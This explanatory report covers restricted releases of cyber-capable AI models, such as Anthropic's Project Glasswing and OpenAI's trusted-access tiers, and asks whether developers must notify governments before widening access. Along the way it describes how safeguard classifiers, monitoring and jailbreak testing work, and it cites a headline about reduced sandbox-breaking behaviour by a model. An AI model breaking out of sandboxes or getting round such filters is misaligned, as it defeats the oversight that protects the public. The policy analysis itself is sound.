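# Restricted releases of frontier AI models to outside companies, and whether developers must notify governments before widening access

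## What a restricted release is, and how notice differs from approval

A restricted preview is a release of an AI model only to organisations that the developer has chosen or a government has accepted. The practice became prominent in April 2026, when Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, decided not to sell its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. It gave the model to roughly 50 organisations for defensive security work, in a programme it calls Project Glasswing. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also limits its most capable security models to customers it has vetted. By June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described selective access as a strategy that the leading laboratories were converging on.

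Both companies give much the same reason. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help attackers as well as the people who fix them. A restricted preview can be the first step of a staged release, in which the developer gives access to successively larger groups, with checks between stages. Each step raises the questions of whether the developer must tell officials before widening access and whether the officials can refuse. Press accounts often fail to distinguish between what the law required, what officials asked for and what companies chose to do, and the answers can differ for each.

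### Access without the weights

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own computers, retrain it to stop refusing requests, or pass it on, and the developer cannot take the copy back.

Anthropic and OpenAI therefore keep the weights of their leading models to themselves and sell access to the models. A customer's software sends text over the internet to a server through an application programming interface (API), the model runs there, and only the output is sent back. Partners in Glasswing could use Mythos Preview through Anthropic's own API or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

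Shevlane (2022) named the arrangement "structured access" and argued that AI software is both information that developers can share and a tool that people can use without receiving a copy. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, GovAI's plain-language account of the idea, uses OpenAI's GPT-3 as an early example. OpenAI kept possession of the copies that researchers studied, and companies needed its approval to build GPT-3 into their products.

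Hosting lets a developer choose its users, because nobody can use the model without an account. Developers differ in how strictly they choose. In April 2026, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted Anthropic's short list of organisations with OpenAI's scheme, in which higher levels of verification unlock stronger capabilities. Hosting also lets the developer monitor use, since every request passes through the server. For Mythos and models of similar ability, Anthropic requires all traffic to be kept for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many innocent-looking requests. However, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, some vetted security customers who already had an agreement that Anthropic would store nothing may keep that agreement for the November 2026 version until a system that monitors data inside the customer's own storage is ready.

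The developer can also cut users off, which it could not do if they had downloaded the weights. Anthropic cut users off on a large scale in June 2026, when it suspended two models under a US export control order.

### An ability that serves both sides

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software ought to prevent, such as reading another person's files. A zero-day vulnerability is one the software's developers do not yet know about, so no fix exists. An exploit is code that uses a vulnerability.

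The search for zero-days is dual-use because defenders and attackers read the same code and look for the same mistakes, and differ only in what they do after finding one. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely by connecting to it. It found another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic reported both flaws to the maintainers, who fixed them, but someone else who found them with the same model could have kept them secret.

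OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request for a working exploit of an already published flaw. A security team would use the exploit to check that its repair works, but a criminal might make the same request. The main reason to vet users is that a developer can tell little from the wording of such a request, so it needs to know who is asking and whose computers are the target.

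Everyone else gets a model with safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring that stop it from helping with dangerous requests. Training teaches the model to decline. Anthropic's filters, called "classifiers", are separate AI systems that check for misuse and can block the main model's answer. When they flag a request about hacking or dangerous biology to Claude Fable 5, the public model Anthropic launched in June 2026, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions and acknowledged that some of the blocked requests are harmless.

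A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A "universal" jailbreak is more serious because it works across many different requests. Outside testers working for rewards spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5's filters without finding one, although the UK government's testers made progress towards one in a brief first attempt. Anthropic does not expect to rule out universal jailbreaks. It says it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can spot them before anyone uses them at scale, which again depends on hosting the model.

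### One model in two versions

Strong filters let a developer sell a model to the public and offer it to selected users with fewer restrictions. Anthropic calls its two versions Fable, which has the full safeguards, and Mythos, which has some of them lifted. The underlying model is the same, and this was still true of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. There are also settings in between. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic planned a programme for biologists that would lift the biology filters and leave the hacking filters on.

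OpenAI goes further and gives a separate version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, extra training that makes it refuse less. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports results from OpenAI's internal test of advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or bypassing a login. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them. Vetted defenders in the Daybreak Blue tier use the same model without its outer filters, and that setup completed 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

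Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests, because the model's own training was already producing the refusals. An official who heard only a phrase like "reduced safeguards for vetted users" could not tell whether the figure was 2% or 95%. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* (2026) reported that OpenAI's next specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, went to a small group of customers in November 2026 with a rating of "Critical" for cyber capability under the company's own safety framework, up from "High". By default, the model accepts API requests only from approved networks.

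### Five ways access can widen

Knowing whether a developer has "released" a model reveals little about who can use it and for what. *Beyond Release* (2025) makes this point about generative AI in general, and breaks access down into resources, technical usability and usefulness. For restricted previews, any change that lets more people use the model, or lets users do more with it, should count as widening access. There are five main changes of this kind.

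1. More organisations. In June 2026 Anthropic announced places for about 150 new partners beside the original 50 or so, each of which had to meet security requirements before it got in, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

2. More people inside an organisation, or among its suppliers and customers. OpenAI can verify a business customer as an organisation and work from a list of approved users, and such a list can grow with no new partner. Security firms also build OpenAI's cyber models into products that they sell on.

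3. More countries or nationalities. The June group of Glasswing partners came from more than 15 countries. Access can also cross a border without leaving the building, because US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export (a "deemed export"). Where such controls apply, an American partner could trigger them by adding one foreign engineer to its user list.

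4. Weaker safeguards. Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and about 60% fewer in cybersecurity, a change that Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported along with Anthropic's assurance that the safeguards are as robust as before. That may well be right. But the number of blocks falls when a filter becomes more accurate and also when it becomes more lenient, so the figure alone cannot settle it.

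5. A stronger version. Existing users of Mythos Preview could move to Mythos 5 on the day it launched. Mythos 5.1 later rediscovered 78.3% of the known vulnerabilities in one of Anthropic's tests, and Mythos 5.2 managed 89.6%.

A stronger version is the easiest of these changes to overlook, because the list of partners can stay the same. Customers in OpenAI's most permissive tier can send requests to a model name ending in "latest", which OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* documentation currently ties to GPT-5.6-Cyber. When OpenAI points that name at a newer model, those customers get the new one. A model's abilities can also change while its name stays fixed. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported on British government tests of a newer build of Mythos Preview about a month after the launch. The newer build completed a simulated attack exercise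 that no model had completed before, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

Use through products is harder to classify. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) distinguishes direct access, where a user can try to steer the model towards harm, from products that run Mythos in the background and return one specific output, such as a list of suggested patches. Anthropic argues that such products carry much less risk, which is probably true as long as they keep users from instructing the model. By November, business customers outside the vetting programme could use a product named Claude Security to have Mythos 5.2 scan their code. These customers benefit from Mythos but cannot prompt it, so a list of people with direct access would leave them out.

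The number of partners is a poor measure of access. Suppose a developer has 50 partners with 40 users each, or 2,000 people in total. Admitting one more partner, a large consultancy with 5,000 users, would lengthen the partner list by only 2% but increase the number of people by 250%, to 7,000. Admitting 50 more firms with 40 users each would double the list but bring the number of people to only 4,000. A rule that required notice whenever the list grew by 10% would therefore apply to the small firms but not to the consultancy. Counting people would fix this, but the developer could still loosen a filter or provide a stronger version of the model without having to give notice.

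### From notice to licence

A government can know about a release without having agreed to it, and there are several levels of involvement between knowing nothing and controlling the release. Each row of this table gives officials more power than the row above.

| What the developer does | What this lets a government do |
|---|---|
| Tells officials afterwards | Learn who has access, and react |
| Notifies them before acting | Prepare, and object before access opens, though the developer may go ahead anyway |
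| Consults them before acting | Influence the plan while it is still open, though the developer decides |
| Needs their approval | Stop the change by refusing |
| Needs a licence | Refuse, attach binding conditions, and punish a developer that ignores them |

The largest difference is between consultation and approval, and it shows when officials don't respond. A developer that only has to give notice can go ahead once any waiting period ends, but one that needs approval has to keep waiting. A slow or understaffed agency therefore causes little trouble for a developer under a duty to notify and a great deal for one that needs approval. Approval can be informal, as when a company agrees not to act without a government's consent, whereas a licence rests on law and carries penalties.

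In practice, a company that only has to give notice may still treat an objection as a refusal, either because it sells to the government or because it expects officials to use a stronger power if it ignores them.

A developer can also notify or consult a government when no law requires it, so an arrangement's place in the table doesn't show whether it was compulsory. Anthropic's wording changed during 2026. In April it mentioned "ongoing discussions with US government officials" about Mythos Preview and its abilities. In June it planned to expand access to Mythos 5 "in consultation with the US government". After the suspension that month, it restored access for a set of US organisations "following the US government's approval". The June phrases fit rows of the table, but the April phrase doesn't, because officials can discuss a model's abilities without seeing a list of who will use it.

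### The agencies

Five public bodies recur in the events of 2026, and only one of them issues licences.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models for the US Commerce Department under voluntary agreements with developers. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which NIST announced in May 2026, provide for evaluations before deployment.

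The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which Congress created in 2021, advises the President on cybersecurity and coordinates national cyber policy from within the White House.

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and also protects the US government's most sensitive networks, so it has a professional interest in both exploiting software flaws and fixing them.

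The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, decides which technologies need a licence before they go to foreign countries or foreign nationals, and it grants or refuses those licences.

The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, was among the outside groups that tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release.

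## Earlier practice, from 2018 to 2025

Technology companies were choosing whom to tell first about dangerous security flaws well before AI models could find them. In 2017 a group of companies kept two serious processor flaws secret for about six months, and Chinese firms learned of them before the US government did. AI developers began holding back their own models in 2019, and the US government first required reports from them in 2023. None of these arrangements required a developer to tell officials before adding users, although the 2023 reporting requirement would probably have applied to a developer that handed over its model's weights.

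### The Meltdown and Spectre embargo

Meltdown and Spectre were flaws in processor design that let a malicious program read data that should have been off-limits to it, such as passwords. The flaws had existed for more than two decades. Cloud companies were especially exposed because one customer on a shared server could spy on the others.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, and several outside researchers independently found the Meltdown and Spectre flaws. The affected manufacturers learned of them in June 2017. Project Zero normally gives a manufacturer 90 days to prepare a fix before it publishes a flaw. But according to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers*, it consulted the companies and set a much longer embargo because the repairs were complicated. The companies planned to disclose the flaws on 9 January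 2018 but had to do so on 3 January, after outsiders worked out that operating system developers were patching something serious.

Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had told some large customers about the flaws before it told the US government, as summarised in The Register's *Intel alerted Chinese cloud giants 'before US govt' about CPU bugs* (2018). The Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba knew in advance, as did Microsoft, Amazon and the chip designer Arm. An official at the Department of Homeland Security said the department had learned of the flaws from the news, and the White House's top cybersecurity official said the NSA had not known either. Smaller American cloud firms also received no advance notice. Bryan Cantrill of Joyent, one such firm, complained that others had "a six-month head start".

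Jake Williams, a security executive who once worked at the NSA, said it was a "near certainty" that the Chinese government knew, because it routinely monitors such communications. He was inferring this from how Chinese surveillance works, and nobody produced evidence of monitoring in this case. Alibaba called the idea "speculative and baseless". Lenovo pointed to its non-disclosure agreement with Intel, which would have given little protection against interception.

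Intel gave two explanations for telling its customers about the flaws before the US government. It told The Register that it had planned to brief the government before 9 January, but the flaws leaked first. According to Global News' *Intel hid security flaws from U.S. officials until they were leaked*, it told Congress that it saw no need to share the flaws with US authorities because hackers had not exploited them. Both explanations can be true if Intel planned only a late courtesy briefing.

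The House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to seven of the companies to ask who had proposed the embargo and why, and when they had told US-CERT, the Homeland Security team that handles such flaws, and CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. None of the seven had told either body before the flaws became public. In February 2018 the Senate Commerce Committee sent the companies ten questions, one of which asked each company to name every outside body it had told beforehand, including US and foreign government agencies, and to give the dates. Senator John Thune said that only IBM had reported contacting the US government before 3 January, at a hearing that July covered in MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy*.

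The companies replied that they had followed standard industry practice. Arm told the senators that researchers had seen malicious code increase only after such flaws became public, so preparing repairs with customers beforehand leaves less for attackers to exploit. This is a good reason to tell customers early, but it doesn't explain why the companies left out the government, which also had computers to repair.

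Senators on the committee were frustrated that the government had learned of the Spectre and Meltdown flaws so late, and wanted the industry to change how it gives notice, according to Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018). The embargo had been a private arrangement that let companies add participants without telling any official, and the hearings did not change this.

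### GPT-2 and staged release

A year later OpenAI applied similar caution to GPT-2, an AI model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abusive posts. It had trained the model in four sizes, measured in parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. Larger versions wrote more reliably, so OpenAI published the smallest first and studied the risks between releases.

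| 2019 | Version published | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Research paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four versions, to help people build detectors |
| August | 774 million | First version of a follow-up report |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report |

The follow-up report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), describes monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. People there had discussed misusing GPT-2, and a few had announced plans, but the monitoring found no clear sharing of malicious code and no large-scale misuse. The report attributes the discussion, which had declined by mid-May, to press coverage of the launch. Monitoring public forums is a reasonable way to learn about amateurs and small-time spammers, but it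 reveals very little about governments, as the report acknowledges. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

OpenAI's agreements with four academic partners (Cornell, the University of Oregon, the University of Texas at Austin and the Middlebury Institute) most closely resemble the previews of 2026. The partners could study larger versions of the model before the public had them. They could not use the model commercially or pass it to anyone else without OpenAI's consent, and they had to update OpenAI on their research every four weeks. They also had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and OpenAI could refuse permission only on safety grounds. OpenAI did not need anyone's consent to widen access itself, though its staff voluntarily discussed the release in Congress. Solaiman and colleagues called it "an open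 question" how a developer that came across misuse should alert people who might be affected.

Many researchers objected in 2019 that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger of GPT-2 and making its work hard to reproduce. Withholding the model delayed the release of a similar one by only a few months. In August, researchers at Brown University published their own version, partly to demonstrate that they could. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to publish another copy but decided against it after talking to other researchers. OpenAI itself concluded that secrecy would no longer work once it had described the model and published the smaller versions.

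*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) raised a different criticism, that outside testers may fear losing their access if they publish unflattering results. It proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose the early users, so that the developer would not select its own evaluators.

Developers continued to use staged release, which depends on their keeping control of the weights between stages. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked after 12 days.

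### Structured access

With GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI stopped releasing the model's files and instead let approved customers use the model on its servers. Shevlane named this arrangement structured access. It needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around the use controls by retraining the system or building a copy.

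GPT-2 does not meet this definition, because anyone who downloaded a version could retrain it. Shevlane also thought releasing smaller versions was a very imprecise way to limit harm, because they were worse at everything, including harmless uses.

The same problem affects other attempts to publish only part of a system. Microsoft researchers built a chatbot, DialoGPT, whose answers were often offensive, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The release did not work on its own, but anyone who found substitute code online had the full chatbot. A developer that hosts its model can make finer distinctions between uses. OpenAI sorted uses of GPT-3 into those it considered generally safe, those it banned and those it judged case by case, and it could change the rules later.

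One objection is that this leaves a company with a commercial interest deciding who gets a powerful technology. Shevlane replies that publishing the weights lets anyone use the model but gives nobody a say over how others use it. On this view, sharing that power requires outside rules for the company's decisions, and governments or independent bodies could set standards for who gets which capabilities. This answers the objection only if someone writes the rules. Nobody had written any for GPT-3, and OpenAI could approve as many customers as it liked.

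### Giving defenders a head start

Structured access gives little guidance on which users should come first. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) addresses that question for models with hacking skills, under the name "differential access". It starts from the premise that developers had mostly asked what an attacker could do with a capability, and rarely which defenders needed it. Attackers may get similar tools anyway by stealing a model, building one or waiting for freely downloadable models to catch up. Refusing everyone access could then leave defenders unable to match their attacks, which the paper calls an "offensive overhang".

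The proposal has six steps. A developer measures the model's cyber capabilities, sets a goal such as securing widely used open-source software, assesses and selects defenders, chooses an approach, and then works out the organisational and technical details. The developer can measure capability on a scale from the UK AI Security Institute, which runs from 0 for no skill to 6 for the skill of a well-resourced state. The highest score counts, so a model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another should be treated as a 5. Developers judge defenders by their maturity, which is how securely and competently they could use the model, and by how much damage a successful attack on them would cause.

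Three broad approaches follow from this:

- *Promote access* suits modest capabilities. The developer opens the model widely and encourages defenders to use it.
- *Manage access* sorts users into tiers. Makers of operating systems might get a model with minimal safeguards, smaller security firms a more limited one, and the public the ordinary version.
- *Deny by default* is for the most dangerous capabilities, and admits only a few defenders. The developer or a government might keep the model to itself and test other organisations' defences for them.

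The report also suggests that developers agree on a standard head start, for example 90 days in which major software makers could search their own products before a wider release. Project Glasswing applied much the same idea in 2026.

The report also describes drawbacks of these schemes. Water utilities, schools and hospitals are frequent targets but would struggle to meet strict entry requirements, so careful selection can widen the gap between rich and poor defenders. The chosen defenders become more attractive targets. Developers may also compete for customers by offering less monitoring. If a government runs the service, it may keep some of the flaws secret for use in its own attacks. The NSA used a flaw known as EternalBlue from at least 2012, and the software's maker could not fix it until 2017.

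*Asymmetry by Design* expects access to widen as defenders fix old flaws. It recommends that companies reassess access at regular checkpoints and consider setting up an internal review body that could suspend access in an emergency while it investigates. The reviewers would be the company's own lawyers, alignment staff and security experts. Governments would mainly provide money and legal protection, and the company would not have to notify them before admitting another tier of users.

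### Coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposed a larger role for the government. It drew on interviews with 66 experts and adapted the method that security researchers use to report software flaws privately before publishing them.

1. A "finder" discovers that a model has a dangerous ability. The finder could be the developer, a testing firm it has hired, an independent researcher or a government evaluator.
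2. The finder reports it to a single "coordinator", ideally a US government office. Some reports would be compulsory and others voluntary.
3. The coordinator sorts the reports and sends the serious ones to a group of agencies responsible for that kind of risk.
4. The "defenders", who include agencies, AI companies and firms in the affected industry, check the finding and prepare for it before it becomes public.

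One worked example closely resembles Anthropic's position two years later. A developer discovers during training that its model has become much better at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, which alerts the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the body that helps protect civilian networks. CISA confirms the result and takes it to the National Security Council. The developer tightens its security, and agencies then work with the developer, using the model to find and repair flaws. When a hostile state builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve very little.

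This story is meant to show the proposal working, and it assumes that the repairs are finished before the rival catches up. The process also depends on attackers either not knowing about the capability or not having access to it, and each additional user makes both conditions somewhat harder to maintain. Companies have their own reasons not to disclose what they find. They told the interviewers they feared that government offices would leak trade secrets. Some test results could also expose them to prosecution, for instance if a model worked out classified nuclear information.

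The proposed office would have had about 15 staff, an initial budget of roughly $8 million a year and between 100 and 1,000 reports to handle. Congress had not created it by the end of 2025. The proposal tied reporting to the discovery of a capability, so even with the office in place, a developer that had already reported what its model could do might have gone from 50 partners to 500 without having to file another report, provided it discovered nothing new.

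### What the US government asked for, 2023 to 2025

The White House began by securing voluntary commitments from seven companies in July 2023, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The companies promised to test their most powerful new models before release, with outsiders doing some of the testing, to share information about risks with governments and one another, and to protect unreleased weights. The commitments were not legally binding, and they left each company free to choose its customers and add more business users without informing anyone.

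President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 made some reporting compulsory. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the President direct parts of industry for national defence. The requirement applied to "dual-use foundation models", meaning powerful general models that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws. Until the Commerce Department wrote a more precise test, it covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³.

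A company above the threshold had to report three kinds of information on an ongoing basis:

- its current and planned training of such models, and how it protected that work from attack;
- who owned and possessed the weights, and how they were protected;
- the results of safety tests in which experts try to make the model misbehave, and what the company had done in response.

The required reports did not cover customer lists. Giving 50 companies access through an API does not change how a developer trained the model or who holds the weights. Giving one of those companies a copy of the weights would have changed who possessed them, so the developer would have had to report it at some point, but it did not have to wait for a reply. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which collected the reports, proposed making them quarterly. On that schedule, officials could have learned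 of a change in possession weeks after it happened.

The duty's legal basis was also uncertain. It relied on section 705 of the Act, which the government had previously used for limited surveys of the defence industry. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* warned that open-ended reporting might not survive a challenge on those grounds, and urged Congress to pass a law instead. No court ruled on the question. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the Bureau had finished its rule.

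Agreements to let governments test models outlasted the order. At the Bletchley Park summit in Britain in November 2023, leading companies agreed to let the UK's new institute examine models before deployment. The testing proved awkward to arrange, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called it "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST announced that the institute would receive both companies' major new models before and after public release and work with them on research into risks and safeguards. Later that year the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release.

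NIST's description of the agreements covers testing and research, but does not mention approving releases or receiving notice of who the customers are. It also describes timing relative to a model's public release. A restricted preview comes before any public release and may never lead to one. An institute that expects to see a model before the public does could therefore receive it after dozens of companies have started using it.

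## How companies were chosen for the first restricted previews, early 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Many of the project's partners had already been using the model for several weeks, so Anthropic had chosen them well before the announcement. OpenAI had started its own scheme in February, in which security workers apply and prove their identity. Anthropic mainly looked for organisations whose software would cause the most harm if hacked, while OpenAI mainly checked applicants' identities and what they wanted the model for.

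### Why Anthropic held the model back

Anthropic's staff began using an early version on 24 February. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests, the company first spent 24 hours checking that the model would not damage its internal systems. It had never run such a check before giving staff a new model.

The usual hacking tests had become too easy for Mythos Preview, which solved all 35 puzzles Anthropic ran from the public Cybench set in each of ten attempts. Anthropic therefore built a harder test from real bugs in the Firefox browser. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found ways to crash Firefox 147 but had turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic sorted the crashes into 50 groups and gave each model five attempts per group. To succeed, a model had to run its own code inside Firefox's JavaScript engine and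 copy a secret file. Mythos Preview did far better than the older models and could exploit four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, unreliably. Anthropic had removed some of the browser's defences for the test, so a success would not have been enough to take over a real user's computer.

Outside its test suites, the model found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, mostly without human guidance. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

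The British government's AI Security Institute also tested the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed a second exercise, set in an industrial plant. Nobody was defending either network, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access, but that the tests could not show how it would perform against well-defended ones.

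Anthropic stated that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules on what precautions a dangerous model needs, did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview. It still rated the risk of catastrophe as low. Anthropic chose to restrict the preview because of a separate concern about hacking, and it was free to relax that restriction.

Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, urged Anthropic to release the model to everyone instead, with filters that refused too much at first, arguing that a developer learns more about a model once the public is using it. Anthropic said its filters were not yet strong enough, and it planned to try new ones on a less capable model first.

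### The first partners and their terms

The launch announcement named Anthropic and eleven other organisations, all American: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 organisations that it did not name but described as builders or maintainers of critical software infrastructure.

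Partners could use the model only for defensive security work. Anthropic expected them to look for flaws in their own code, examine finished programs without the source code, protect laptops and other devices, and carry out penetration tests, in which a team attacks a system with its owner's permission. The unnamed organisations could also scan open-source software.

Anthropic monitored their requests with filters that looked for three kinds of use:

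- prohibited uses, such as writing a computer worm, which hardly ever have an innocent purpose;
- high-risk uses that are sometimes legitimate, such as developing an exploit;
- common security tasks that could still do harm, such as searching for vulnerabilities.

Anthropic planned to block prohibited uses and most high-risk uses of its public models. It blocked nothing for Glasswing partners, because it did not want to interrupt defenders it trusted. If a partner's employee or an intruder using a stolen login had asked the model to write a worm, the filters could have alerted Anthropic but would not have stopped the model from answering. Preventing misuse therefore depended heavily on which partners Anthropic chose and how well they guarded their accounts.

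Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage, or about $2 million each if some 50 organisations shared it equally. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it generated. This was expensive compared with the $8 and $40 that Anthropic was charging by November for the more capable Mythos 5.2. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security groups, including $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

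Anthropic's partners would share information and good practice with one another "to the extent they're able", and Anthropic would publish what it had learned within 90 days. OpenAI had set stricter reporting terms in 2019, when it required the universities studying GPT-2 to send it an update every four weeks. Anthropic's announcement did not mention any duty on partners to report to a government.

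### Choosing by importance

Fortune (2026) quoted Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and policy chief, describing the partners as "some of the world's most important companies and organizations". Anthropic gave a more precise criterion when it announced a second group on 2 June. It said that a successful attack on any of these partners' code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

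This test counts the people who depend on the code, so a small organisation can pass it. The wolfSSL project maintains encryption software that runs on billions of devices, and Mythos Preview found a flaw there that would have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. A hospital group with three million patients would fall far short of 100 million, but the company that supplies its record-keeping software might qualify. Starting with the supplier makes sense because one repair protects every customer who installs it. But this doesn't help with software the hospital wrote itself, and the hospital still needs staff to install the patches.

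The figure is also Anthropic's own estimate, and the company did not publish its method. "Most" also means that some partners may be below the threshold. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would surely pass any test of this kind. They also sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services, and an outsider cannot tell whether commercial ties helped any of the less obvious candidates get chosen.

An organisation's importance is a poor guide to how well it would protect the model, so Anthropic needed the security requirements as a separate check. Because the June announcement did not list these requirements, outsiders cannot judge whether they covered contractors, overseas staff or shared accounts.

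*Asymmetry by Design* warned in 2025 that careful selection could leave out water utilities and hospitals. Anthropic acknowledged in June that power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware had not been well represented among the first partners, and chose many of its new partners from those industries. It planned to prioritise other infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers next. It expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced tools, which is more than any company could select by hand.

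### OpenAI's verified defenders

OpenAI designed its scheme for large numbers of users from the beginning. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot on 5 February, along with $10 million in credits for defenders. Individuals who proved their identity would get fewer refusals during security work. Researchers who needed an even more permissive model could express interest in an invitation-only programme. The ban on stealing data, making malware and testing systems without permission applied to everyone.

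The identity check was mostly automatic. Users submitted a photo of a government ID, which the company Persona processed. Anyone who wanted the strongest tools still had to fill in a separate application form (Willison, 2026).

On 14 April, a week after Anthropic's launch, OpenAI said it was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a less restricted version of its main model that could analyse compiled programs for malware and flaws without the source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argued that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI wanted access to depend on objective criteria, such as proof of identity, that software could increasingly apply automatically.

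By May the scheme had three levels.

| Level | Intended work |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, open to everyone | Ordinary programming and office work, with the standard safeguards |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Most defensive work, such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking patches |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, in limited preview | Penetration tests and other authorised attacks, with stronger checks on the user |

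OpenAI illustrated the difference with a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The standard model would not write an exploit for it. With Trusted Access, the same model wrote one and prepared a vulnerable practice server to run it on, but refused to try it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool to attack the live site and tested it on the practice server. OpenAI said this first preview was not much more skilled than GPT-5.5 and differed mainly in being more willing to help.

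Besides requiring ID, OpenAI could ask applicants at the higher levels about their organisation, its security skills and the work they planned to do, and it did not approve everyone. A large contract did not entitle a customer to GPT-5.5-Cyber. Users could work only on systems that they owned or had explicit permission to test, and they could not resell the access or build it into products for their own customers. OpenAI also considered how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity in general, a judgement about importance much like Anthropic's.

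In May, OpenAI put these tools into a broader programme named Daybreak. IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race* listed eight launch partners, three of which (Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks) were also among the named Glasswing organisations. In June, ITPro reported on a partner programme that made an exception to the ban on passing access to customers, letting security companies use GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access in the products and services they sell.

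The account checks became stricter over the summer. From June, individuals with access to the most permissive models had to use phishing-resistant logins, and from 1 September OpenAI required a physical security key for every individual Daybreak account. Users also had to make legal declarations about their work.

### Whom each method leaves out

Independent researchers fared worst under Glasswing. They look for flaws in other people's software and have no important code of their own, so they had no obvious claim to a place. Anthropic did invite open-source maintainers to apply through a separate programme. Independent researchers could apply to OpenAI, but those who work under a pseudonym would have had to give up their anonymity. The requirement for explicit permission also excluded research on commercial products whose makers had not given it.

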